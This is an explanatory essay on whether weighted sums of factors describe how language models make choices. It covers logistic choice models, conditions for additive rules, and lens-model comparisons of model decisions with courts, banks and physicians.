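# Do weighted sums of factors describe how language models decide?

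## What it means to describe a decision by weights

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. People now also use these programs to make decisions, such as which applicant to interview, which supplier to use, or which flat to rent. Nobody can simply read the reasons for a decision from the billions of numbers inside the program, so researchers and users tend to summarise its behaviour as a short list of factors with a weight on each, as in "experience counts twice as much as price". Psychologists have summarised human judgment this way since at least the 1950s. How much such a list explains depends on where its weights came from and how the person quoting them interprets them.

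### A choice between two flats

Suppose a user asks a model to choose between two flats. Flat A is cheap, medium-sized and noisy. Flat B has a medium price and is large and quiet. Price, size and noise are the *factors*: features of an option that may affect the decision. Each factor takes one of three *levels* (low, medium or high), and coding these as −1, 0 and 1 makes arithmetic possible. A *weight* is the number that gives the change in an option's score when a factor rises by one unit. With some invented weights, the score of a flat is a weighted sum:

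score = −2.0 × price + 0.8 × size − 0.4 × noise

Flat A scores 2.0 + 0 − 0.4 = 1.6 and flat B scores 0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The logistic function turns the gap between the two scores into a probability of choosing A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.6 − 1.2)) = 1 / (1 + 0.67) ≈ 0.60

The gap of 0.4 is also the *log-odds* of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that A is chosen and the probability that it isn't. Splitting the gap by factor shows how much each factor adds to it.

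| Factor | Flat A | Flat B | Difference (A − B) | Weight | Contribution to log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Size | 0 | 1 | −1 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Noise | 1 | −1 | +2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | | | +0.4 |

Price contributes most to this choice. Noise has half the weight of size but contributes as much, because the flats differ by two levels of noise and only one of size. "Size counts twice as much as noise" therefore means that one step in size counts twice as much as one step in noise, and the ratio would change if someone coded noise in decibels.

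A weight also has a fixed effect on the log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting log-odds. If new windows reduce flat A's noise from high to medium, its log-odds rise from 0.4 to 0.8 and its probability rises from 60% to 69%. If flat A had started at log-odds of 3, the same windows would have raised its probability only from 95.3% to 96.8%.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted a rule of this form to models' choices between pairs of drugs, public policies and software packages, using four factors with three levels each. Their formula also includes a constant to account for any bias towards whichever option is labelled A.

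The flat formula treats each factor separately. A factor's *main effect* is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factors. An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For example, noise might hardly matter in a cheap flat but matter a lot in an expensive one. Adding the term −0.3 × price × noise to the score would express this. Going from low to high noise would then lower a cheap flat's score by 0.2 points and an expensive flat's score by 1.4.

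A rule can also add up separate contributions from each factor without giving each factor a single slope. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, since superseded, score freelancers for projects. The model marked freelancers down for charging either more or less than the client's target rate. With a single weight per euro, the two penalties would have largely cancelled out, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each level of the rate.

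### What a probability means for a language model

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that this draw is why the same prompt can give different answers.

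The conversion uses the softmax function. In the standard form given in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), the probability of token i is e^(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where z is a token's score and T is the *temperature*, a setting that spreads the probabilities out or concentrates them. If the flats are labelled 1 and 2, only those two tokens matter, and T is 1, then the probability of choosing flat 1 is the logistic function of z₁ − z₂. The log-odds of this one-token choice are therefore a difference between two scores inside the model. But neither score has to be a weighted sum of price, size and noise, because the logistic step comes last and the network may have computed z₁ and z₂ in any way.

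When the answer is a single token, researchers can sometimes read its probability directly instead of sampling. Wasson and colleagues did this with five models that had to pick the morally worse of two situations. In every model, the labels 1 and 2 together had at least 98% of the probability on average. This method doesn't work for models that write out reasoning before they answer, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning, which can differ from run to run. For those models, researchers usually send the same prompt many times and count the answers.

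The overall share of replies that choose an option doesn't show whether a model's choice varies on any single prompt. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4, with reasoning switched on, a simple two-player game and collected 40 replies to each version of the prompt. Where the payoffs favoured one action, the model chose that action in all 40 replies for 65 of 72 versions. Where the payoffs favoured neither, it chose whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first half the time, so the pooled replies split evenly even though the model gave the same answer every time it saw the same version. Similarly, a 60% share for flat A could come from a 60–40 draw on every prompt, or from always choosing A on six out of ten prompt versions and never on the other four.

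Even with the temperature set to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token, answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of this variation to server load, because the number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers, which changes the results.

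### Three sources of weights

Regression on decisions finds the weights with which the formula best fits a set of the model's choices. A conjoint experiment varies several factors at once, usually at random, and compares the model's choices across the levels of each factor. Self-report means asking the model for its weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, for instance, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models how heavily they weighed ceiling height or floor area when choosing between condos.

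Regression and conjoint experiments give *estimated weights*, and self-report gives *reported weights*. The first two methods overlap a good deal, since researchers often analyse a conjoint experiment with a regression. The experiment also lets researchers control which combinations of levels the model sees. This helps because in a list of real flats the large ones are mostly the expensive ones, so it is hard to tell whether size or price affected the choice.

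### Prediction, average effect and process

Someone who says that price has a weight of −2.0 may be making any of three claims.

The most modest claim is that the formula allows **prediction**, meaning that anyone who puts the levels into it will usually get the model's answer. For numerical scores, fit is commonly measured by *R-squared*, the share of the variation in the scores that the formula accounts for. It is 0 for a formula that does no better than guessing the average every time and 1 for a perfect fit. A stricter test is *held-out prediction*, in which researchers fit the weights on some decisions and check them on others. Freedman and Toni fitted their weights on 400 decision problems and tested them on 100 new ones. Across four families of models, each with and without reasoning, the formula matched 80.4% of the choices. A rule that gave all factors equal weight was 11% less accurate,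 so the fitted weights captured more than a count of advantages.

Whether 80% accuracy is high depends on how consistent the model is. If a model chooses flat A with probability 0.60, a formula with the right weights will predict A and be wrong for 40% of replies.

A claim about an **average effect** is a causal claim that changing one factor, and nothing else, changes the choice or the score by a certain amount on average. Good prediction is not enough to support it, because a formula can predict well from a factor that is only correlated with the one that matters. Hoffmann and colleagues could make the claim because they built every combination of their factors, pairing 10,800 freelancer profiles with each of 16 project descriptions, so that no factor was correlated with any other. On average, too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points on a ten-point scale, and technical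 skills quite different from those requested lowered it by 0.7.

An average effect can be accurate without matching the effect in any particular case. In the example of the flats with the interaction term, high rather than low noise takes 0.2 points off a cheap flat and 1.4 off an expensive one. If half the flats in an experiment are cheap and half are expensive, the average reduction is 0.8, which matches neither group. If nine in ten are cheap, the average falls to 0.32, even though the model hasn't changed.

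The claim about **process** is the strongest. It holds that between prompt and answer the model represents price, size and noise, multiplies each by something like its weight, and adds the results. Writers easily move from weaker claims to this one. The hiring study is careful at first. It says that it does not assume the model is linear, and after its weighted sum reached an R-squared of 0.90, it concludes that the model behaves "as if" it applied such a sum. The study then fitted a random forest, a flexible method that can pick up interactions, which reached 0.93. From this small gain it inferred that the model's "evaluation logic is largely additive in practice". The comparison supports a statement about the scores, but "evaluation logic" sounds like a statement about how the model arrived at them.

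Plunkett and colleagues explicitly claim that weights describe the process behind a model's decisions. They trained two OpenAI models on choices that followed known weighted sums, used logistic regression to estimate weights from the models' new choices, and called these the weights that actually guided the decisions. The training makes a weighted-sum process more plausible than usual. But the regression was fitted only to the models' choices, and the network could have made the same choices through a different computation.

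### Hoffman's paramorphic representation

Psychologists had already studied this problem in human judges. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, the psychologist Paul Hoffman (1960) modelled judgments as a weighted sum of the information given to the judge, at a time when it was common to think that experienced clinicians read a patient's test results as a pattern no simple formula could capture. Two of his judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information each, then did it again some days later. The best weighted sum correlated 0.948 with one judge's ratings and 0.829 with the other's. After Hoffman allowed for the judges' inconsistency between the two sittings, the first figure rose to 1, so the formula predicted everything predictable about that judge's ratings.

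Hoffman argued that even a formula that perfectly fits a judge's ratings would not reveal the mental process behind them. If X + Y predicts the ratings, then √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well when the total is positive, because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². The ratings therefore can't show whether the judge adds two numbers or squares, multiplies, sums and takes a root.

He took the name from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures. Mineralogists call calcite that has formed from aragonite a paramorph of it. Like the chemical formula, a *paramorphic* representation of judgment is correct at its own level but doesn't describe the structure underneath.

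The flats give a starker case than Hoffman's algebra. A model could always take the cheaper flat, look at size only if the prices tie, and look at noise only if the sizes tie as well. This lexicographic rule involves no weighing. Yet a weighted sum with weights of −9 for price, 3 for size and −1 for noise picks the same flat in every possible pair, because one step of price is worth 9 points and the largest possible differences in size and noise together come to only 8. The weighted sum would therefore predict held-out choices with 100% accuracy. Later simulations show how often a fit misleads in less tidy cases. Wasson and colleagues make a similar argument about moral choices. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the options can have produced its choices, but choices that do fit a ranking may still have come from a process that involved no moral weighing.

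The judges' own accounts did not settle the matter for Hoffman either. He asked them to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to importance. The weighted sum reproduced one judge's ratings almost perfectly, but that judge's points matched the estimated weights less well than the other judge's did. A psychologist in a related study said that he read certain test scores in combination and mostly ignored scores near the average. A formula based on his description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suspected that people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That may be so, but by Hoffman's own argument, the psychologist could also have been doing much of what he described, even though a weighted sum produced similar ratings.

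None of this troubled Hoffman much, because he thought a model that predicts well is enough for scientific purposes. His colleague Lewis Goldberg (1970) reviewed the following decade of work in *Man versus Model of Man* and found that, for many kinds of clinical decision, a linear formula predicted judges' decisions about as well as the judges' own consistency allowed. But he thought that using such formulas to explain how clinicians combine information was "probably somewhat inappropriate".

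The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to predict more choices of the same kind, but it matters once the options change. For example, one of two equally large flats might be one step cheaper but next to a building site, which makes it ten units noisier on the old scale. The weighted sum gives this flat 9 points for price, subtracts 10 for noise and predicts that the model will reject it, whereas the lexicographic model chooses it.

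## When choices can be written as a weighted sum

Weights of −9, 3 and −1 reproduce every choice of the lexicographic rule for flats, but some other patterns of choice don't fit any weights. In the 1960s, economists and mathematical psychologists worked out which patterns fit. The conditions they found depend only on the choices made, so a researcher can check them without knowing how a person or language model decides.

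An additive rule scores each option separately and picks the one with the higher score. Because the scores are separate, preferences can't run in a circle, and adding a third option can't change which of two others scores higher. If a model's answers vary, "prefers A to B" can mean that it picks A more than half the time. Under the logistic formula, ignoring any bias towards a label, this happens exactly when A has the higher score.

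### Additive and linear rules

For an option with levels x₁, x₂, …, xₙ on n factors, an additive rule has the form

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Each function vᵢ turns the level of one factor into points. The rule is linear if every vᵢ is a weight times the level. It can be additive without being linear when a factor is best at a middle value, as the freelancers' rates were. Suppose a user wants to live near a tram stop but not right beside it. Distances of 50 metres, 400 metres and 2 kilometres, coded −1, 0 and 1, might earn 0, 2 and 0 points. The best straight line through these points is horizontal, so a linear regression would give distance a weight of zero, even though the right distance is worth as much as one step in price in the first formula for flats.

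Decision analysts, who help organisations make complicated choices, often use curves for this reason. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe a 1998 scoring method that added up points on 134 factors to compare 43 proposed systems for the US Air Force. For each factor, the project teams agreed whether the points should follow a straight line, a curve that levelled off, a curve that steepened or an S-shape.

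### Preferential independence

Some factors are *preferentially independent* of the rest if the preference between two options that share the same levels on the rest doesn't depend on what those shared levels are. In symbols, let x and y be two combinations of levels on the chosen factors, let z and z′ be any two combinations on the remaining factors, and read ≿ as "is at least as good as". Then:

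(x, z) ≿ (y, z) implies (x, z′) ≿ (y, z′)

If this holds for every subset of the factors, the factors are *mutually* preferentially independent. Any additive rule meets this condition, because the shared levels add the same points to both options and cancel out.

Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, give the example of diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Here the preference between two levels of one factor reverses, which is easy to notice. Other violations are harder to see. The flat formula with an interaction between price and noise was:

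score = −2.0 × price + 0.8 × size − 0.4 × noise − 0.3 × price × noise

Under this formula, a lower price, a larger size and less noise always raise the score, whatever the other levels are. But the trade-off between size and noise depends on price:

| Price of both flats | Score of large, noisy flat | Score of medium-sized, quiet flat | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.7 | 2.1 | Large, noisy |
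| High | −1.9 | −1.3 | Medium-sized, quiet |

No additive rule can produce both rows. Once the points for price cancel, the first row requires "large and noisy" to earn more points than "medium-sized and quiet", and the second requires the opposite. A researcher who changed one factor at a time and recorded which flat the model preferred would never find this violation.

In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, the economist Gérard Debreu (1960) proved that mutual preferential independence guarantees an additive rule if at least three factors affect the preferences and the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. The points are then unique, apart from the choice of a common unit and of a zero for each factor. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa presented the independence condition to decision analysts in a 1976 textbook.

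Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes in the levels can't overturn a clear preference. A lexicographic rule breaks this requirement if price can take any value, because a flat that costs slightly more loses however large it is. The weight of −9 worked only because price had three levels. If price differences can be arbitrarily small, no weight on price is large enough to outweigh size in every case. The rule satisfies preferential independence, but it has no additive form.

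Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many decision analysts blame violations of independence on a poor choice of factors. For the diners, an analyst could replace "wine" with "how well the wine suits the dish", and a weighted sum might then describe their choices. This is often sensible, but it changes what the weights mean, and no one can infer from a large weight on suitability whether a diner likes red wine.

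### Double cancellation

With only two factors, preferential independence is too weak to guarantee an additive rule. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory for this case in 1964, using a condition called *double cancellation*. Let a, b and c be levels of price, and d, e and f levels of size:

if (b, d) ≿ (a, e) and (c, e) ≿ (b, f), then (c, d) ≿ (a, f)

An additive rule must obey this, because the two premises amount to

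v₁(b) + v₂(d) ≥ v₁(a) + v₂(e)

v₁(c) + v₂(e) ≥ v₁(b) + v₂(f)

and adding them makes v₁(b) and v₂(e) cancel, which leaves v₁(c) + v₂(d) ≥ v₁(a) + v₂(f).

An abstract example from Bouyssou and Pirlot shows how choices can fail this test. The table uses flats instead of their letters and ranks nine flats from best (1) to worst (9).

| | Large | Medium-sized | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 1 | 3 | 4 |
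| Medium price | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| High price | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranking satisfies independence, since cheaper is better in every column and larger is better in every row. But the large flat at a medium price (2) beats the medium-sized flat at a low price (3), so going from medium-sized to large must be worth more than going from a medium to a low price. The medium-sized flat at a high price (7) beats the small one at a medium price (8), so going from small to medium-sized must be worth more than going from a high to a medium price. Going from small to large must then be worth more than going from a high to a low price, so the large flat at a high price should beat the small one at a low price. Instead, the large flat ranks sixth and the small one ranks fourth.

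Luce and Tukey showed that independence and double cancellation together guarantee an additive rule if the levels are fine enough for a gain on one factor to match a gain on the other exactly, and if no gain is infinitely larger than another.

Experiments usually have only a few levels per factor, so they don't meet the first requirement. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that no finite list of similar conditions is enough for every finite set of options. A more direct test is to write each preference as an inequality between two sums of points, then use linear programming to determine whether any points satisfy all the inequalities at once. If a model's answers vary, some inequalities may fail just because the sample was small, so a failed test doesn't prove that the underlying preferences are non-additive.

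Even if an additive rule fits a model's choices, those choices may not determine the points when each factor has only a few levels. Another example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, again recast as flats, has three prices and two sizes. From best to worst, the order is large at a low price, large at a medium price, small at a low price, large at a high price, small at a medium price and small at a high price. If a low price earns 3 points, a high price 0, a large flat 3 and a small flat 0.5, the order is the same whether a medium price earns 1 point or 2. Moving from a high to a medium price could therefore provide either one third or two thirds of the benefit of moving from a high to a low price. To narrow this down, a researcher needs more levels or information about how often the model makes each choice.

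### A weight needs a range

Suppose a fitted rule gives rent a weight of −0.01 per euro and size a weight of 0.1 per square metre. If the flats on offer differ by up to 20 square metres, size can change the score by up to 2 points. Rent can change it by only 1 point if rents differ by up to 100 euros, but by 5 points if they differ by up to 500 euros. Whether rent matters most therefore depends on how much the flats differ, even when the weights stay the same.

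Decision analysts often build the range into the weight. In the form that Smith and Dyer give, each factor's points run from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and the weights add up to 1:

V(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Price then has a weight of 1/3 in the first set of flats and 5/7 in the second. Both the weight per euro and this normalised weight are legitimate. The weight per euro is a rate of exchange, while the normalised weight measures how much the factor can change the score within a given set of options. If the points for rent follow a curve, even the average weight per euro depends on the range of rents.

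Choosing weights without considering the range of each factor can lead to absurd choices. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, imagines a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and each factor is scored from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best. The cheapest car gets 7 points from price alone and wins. The most expensive car is the best on everything else but gets only 3 points, because the $200 difference spans the whole price scale. Adjusting the weights for the ranges reduces the weight of price to about 0.18, and the most expensive car wins.

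People tend not to make this adjustment when they state weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people's weights changed less than the theory requires. Monat gives their average adjustment as 0.34 on an index from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The shortfall was smaller when the researchers inferred weights by regression than when they asked people for ratios of importance. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that weights hardly responded to the range when people were asked directly how important each factor was. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for these direct questions and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people had to trade one factor against another.

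Bouyssou and Pirlot think that asking whether one factor is "more important" than another "makes no sense". They are right if the answer is meant to be used directly in the formula. But someone who says that price is important may be thinking of the prices they usually encounter, rather than the three on offer. To make use of this, Monat suggests fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at $4,000 and $6,000 for a television, so that stated weights can stay the same when the options change. Anyone reporting the weights still has to include the ends of each scale.

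### Weights and noise

In a logistic regression, the weights also depend on how consistently the model chooses. The formula with the noise written out is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V(A) − V(B))/s))

where s is the *noise scale*. A larger s brings every probability closer to 50%. Doubling all the points and s together leaves every probability the same, so choices can reveal only the ratio of the weights to s. Regression software in effect sets s to 1.

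Suppose two models choose between flats using the same weights for price, size and noise (−2.0, 0.8 and −0.4), but the random error in the second model's choices has twice the scale. A regression on the second model's choices will give weights of −1.0, 0.4 and −0.2. The weights are halved because the second model makes the same trade-offs less consistently, not because price matters half as much to it. Where the first model chooses flat A 60% of the time, the second chooses it 55% of the time.

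For a model that answers with a single token, a user can produce this difference by changing the temperature. The softmax function divides the token scores by the temperature, so if the two labels have nearly all the probability, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds and every estimated weight. The network's computation is the same at both temperatures.

The noise also includes the effects of any factors the formula leaves out. If street loudness affects a model's choices but the regression omits it, the estimated weights on price and size will usually move towards zero, even if loudness is uncorrelated with both in the experiment. Two researchers who study the same model with different lists of factors can therefore get different raw weights for price.

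Ratios of weights within a model avoid the problem. Weights of −0.01 per euro and 0.1 per square metre mean that an extra square metre is worth 10 euros of rent, and so do weights of −0.005 and 0.05. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic rule to medical decisions by language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. The models could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers estimated the weights that each model implicitly placed on missed diagnoses and deferrals, and reported both only as ratios to the weight on false alarms.

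Ratios become unstable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. The raw weights are still useful because larger ones mean more predictable choices.

### Interactions and the choice of scale

Whether two factors interact can depend on whether we measure their effects in log-odds or probability. Suppose a flat starts with log-odds of 0, and a balcony and a lift each add 2.

| Features | Log-odds | Probability of choice |
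|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| Balcony or lift | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both | 4 | 0.98 |

The lift adds 2 to the log-odds with or without a balcony, so the two don't interact on that scale. It adds 0.38 to the probability without a balcony but only 0.10 with one, which is a large interaction. The probabilities couldn't have been additive, because 0.50 + 0.38 + 0.38 is more than 1.

An interaction can also appear in log-odds but not in probability. If two features each raise the probability by 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.70 and then to 0.90, the log-odds rise by 0.85 for the first feature and 1.35 for the second. So a researcher who reports an interaction in a language model's choices, or the absence of one, needs to say which scale they used.

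*Removable* interactions disappear under some rescaling that keeps the outcomes in the same order. Products of positive quantities are the simplest example. Smith and Dyer consider a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years and a function u of yearly consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(quality) + ½ ln(years) + ln(u(consumption))

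This sum ranks lives exactly as the product does.

But the points in the sum have to follow the right curves. This person would naturally give 0.6 as the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1. In the additive form the midpoint is about 0.45, because its logarithm is halfway between the logarithms of 0.2 and 1. Smith and Dyer show that an analyst who accepts 0.6, and treats the other factors the same way, would add the original quantities instead of their logarithms and could rank some lives wrongly.

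Rescaling the probabilities in a way that preserves their order cannot remove a reversal in the direction of a factor's effect. Suppose furniture raises the probability that a model chooses a flat from 0.30 to 0.70 when the lease is short but lowers it from 0.60 to 0.40 when the lease is long. After any such rescaling, furniture will still have a positive effect for the short lease and a negative one for the long lease, whereas an additive rule gives it the same effect in both. For the same reason, rescaling cannot make a rule additive if one factor has an effect at some levels of another factor but none at others.

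Interactions can also be irremovable without any single factor reversing, as in the ranking that violates double cancellation. Whether a researcher can detect this depends on which factors the experiment varies. In the flat formula with the interaction, if every flat is medium-sized, then

2.67 − score = 0.3 × (price + 1.33) × (noise + 6.67)

Both brackets are positive at every level, so taking logarithms removes the interaction between price and noise. If size also varies, the trade-off between size and noise reverses as price changes, so no rescaling can make the rule additive.

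## Estimating weights from a model's past decisions

A researcher can fit a weighted sum to a record of decisions without first testing whether an additive rule could have produced them. Psychologists call this *policy capturing* because they read the weights as the judge's policy. Hoffman's study of intelligence ratings used this method. Regression returns weights for almost any set of decisions, so how well they describe the policy depends heavily on the cases, the coding and the type of regression.

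### From cases to weights

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how twelve language models weigh four values in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). Each of its 50 cases describes a patient and offers two defensible recommendations. Neither recommendation is better on every value, because choosing one that was would not show how a model trades one value against another.

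Next they coded the factors. A recommendation scored 1 on a value it promoted, −1 on a value it violated and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second recommendation's scores from the first's gives four differences, written Δ, each between −2 and 2. The researchers put every case to every model ten times and fitted a logistic regression for each model:

log-odds of the first recommendation = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

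Finally, they converted the four weights into shares that add up to 1. Beneficence had the largest share for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (0.68), nonmaleficence for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.53), and autonomy for a panel of 25 physicians (0.44).

With dozens of factors and few decisions, an ordinary regression can end up fitting accidents of the sample. Researchers often *regularise* it by adding a penalty for large weights. *Ridge* regression picks the weights that minimise

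−ln(likelihood) + (λ/2) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The likelihood is the probability the formula assigns to the observed decisions, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A larger λ pulls the weights more strongly towards zero. Plunkett and colleagues did much the same thing by assuming in advance that each weight came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which corresponds to λ = 1.

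The format of the cases also affects the results. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), forty recruiters judged either 60 real résumés or coded profiles of the same applicants. The factors accounted for more of the variation in judgments when recruiters saw profiles, and the recruiters also used the factors differently. Likewise, weights estimated from a language model's decisions about tables may not hold when the model reads full documents.

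### Brunswik's lens model

Policy capturing can also compare a judge with the world. The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought of judges as seeing a hidden quantity through a "lens" of visible cues, each only partly reliable. Suppose a language model estimates the rents of flats from their listings, and a researcher codes each flat's size and distance from the centre. One regression predicts the actual rents from these two factors, and a second predicts the model's estimates from the same two factors. The *lens model equation*, which dates from 1964, connects them:

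r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

All five terms are correlations:

- r_a, or *achievement*, is the correlation between the model's estimates and the actual rents.
- R_e is the correlation between the actual rents and the predictions of the first regression. It measures how predictable rents are from the coded factors.
- R_s is the correlation between the model's estimates and the predictions of the second regression.
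- G, or *matching*, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained.

If R_e is 0.7, R_s is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0.3, the first product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50 and the second is 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.60 = 0.13. Their sum, the achievement, is 0.63. About a fifth of it comes from agreement that the weights don't capture.

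That agreement can arise in several ways. Some listings might mention that a flat needs renovation, which isn't among the coded factors but lowers both the actual rent and the model's estimate. Or a balcony might add to the rent only on upper floors, and the model's estimates might reflect this. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) lists such use of cues in combination among the reasons why C can differ from zero. C alone doesn't show whether the agreement comes from an omitted factor or an interaction. A C of zero also doesn't show that the model adds up factors, because the model might apply an interaction that real rents don't follow. The unexplained part of its estimates would then match nothing in the rents.

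Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged these terms over 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, all with human judges. Achievement was 0.55, G was 0.81, R_e and R_s were about 0.8, and C was only 0.05. But C averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave judges the cue values and 0.13 when judges had to work them out for themselves, apparently because those judges also used information the researchers hadn't coded. A language model reading a long case file also has to work out the cue values for itself. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left C out because it is usually small. That is reasonable for a study of accuracy, but C matters when the question is whether weights describe a judge.

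Researchers usually call R_s "consistency", since a person who applies the same rule unevenly will have a low R_s. The name fits language models less well. If a model gives the same answer every time it sees a case, an R_s of 0.8 means that the weighted sum misses part of its rule. (*Represented but misread* (2026) adds a second lens inside the model, between what it represents and what it answers.)

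### Ten models, a court and a bank

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used this approach to compare language models with two institutions. The first was the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 of its decisions on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no factors, such as aspects of delay or access to a lawyer. Ten models then received structured profiles of the cases and decided them. Using the same factors, Weller and Barkett fitted one ridge logistic regression to the court's decisions and one to each model's.

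To compare two sets of weights, they used the *cosine similarity*, which multiplies the weights factor by factor, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. It is 1 when the weights are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Doubling all of one decision-maker's weights doesn't change it, so it isn't affected by noisier choices producing smaller weights.

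The second comparison used the German Credit dataset, which lists 20 factors for each of 1,000 borrowers. Five of the models classified the borrowers as good or bad risks, and the analysis used 600 of the borrowers, half good and half bad.

| Model | Court | Credit | Credit, after hearing the bank's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
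| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | | |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | | |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.71 | | |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 | | |
| Mistral Large | 0.08 | | |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

The court's own weights predict its decisions only moderately well, with an *AUC* of 0.714. AUC is the probability that the formula scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen non-violation, and guessing would yield 0.5. A cosine of 0.84 with the court therefore means that the three leading models agree closely with the part of the court's behaviour that a weighted sum of these factors can express, and that part leaves a lot out.

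Across the ten models and three versions of the prompt, the cosine correlated 0.85 with the share of cases that a model decided as the court had. We would expect much of this correlation from the logic of the lens model equation, although the equation was written for numerical judgments. R_e is the same for every model, so better matching raises agreement unless R_s or C falls. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the high-scoring models decide the way the court does.

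In the second version of the prompt, Weller and Barkett told the models which factors the court treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators. The cosine rose for eight of the ten models. The gains were statistically significant for GPT-5.4-nano (−0.21 to 0.70), Claude Haiku 4.5 (−0.06 to 0.63) and Minimax M2.7 (0.59 to 0.77). In the third version, the researchers told each model how its earlier weights had differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. This helped Claude Haiku even more, but Grok's cosine fell from 0.84 to 0.50.

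The credit results were very different. Without guidance, the models classified 44% to 54% of borrowers correctly, about as often as a coin toss would, while the regression on the dataset's own labels reached 71.5%. Yet the 20 factors predicted the *models'* classifications with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94, so each model had a fairly predictable policy and wasn't choosing at random. The policies differed a lot, with the share of borrowers classified as good risks ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek to 68% for GPT-5.4-mini.

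Telling the models the bank's weights moved their own weights only slightly towards the bank's. The models put more weight on the borrower's checking account, the length of the loan and its amount. But the weight on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models, and the weight on the variable for sex and marital status hardly changed. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may have resisted the bank's use of protected characteristics, but add that the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy. Comparing these two factors with employment tenure, property and housing, which the bank weighted similarly, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

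A more basic problem with the bank's "policy" is that the labels record whether borrowers complied with their credit contracts, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same data. Weller and Barkett describe the labels as the bank's decisions, but the data include only loans that were granted, between 1973 and 1975. A regression on the labels therefore estimates which borrowers repaid, which in Brunswik's terms describes the world rather than a judge.

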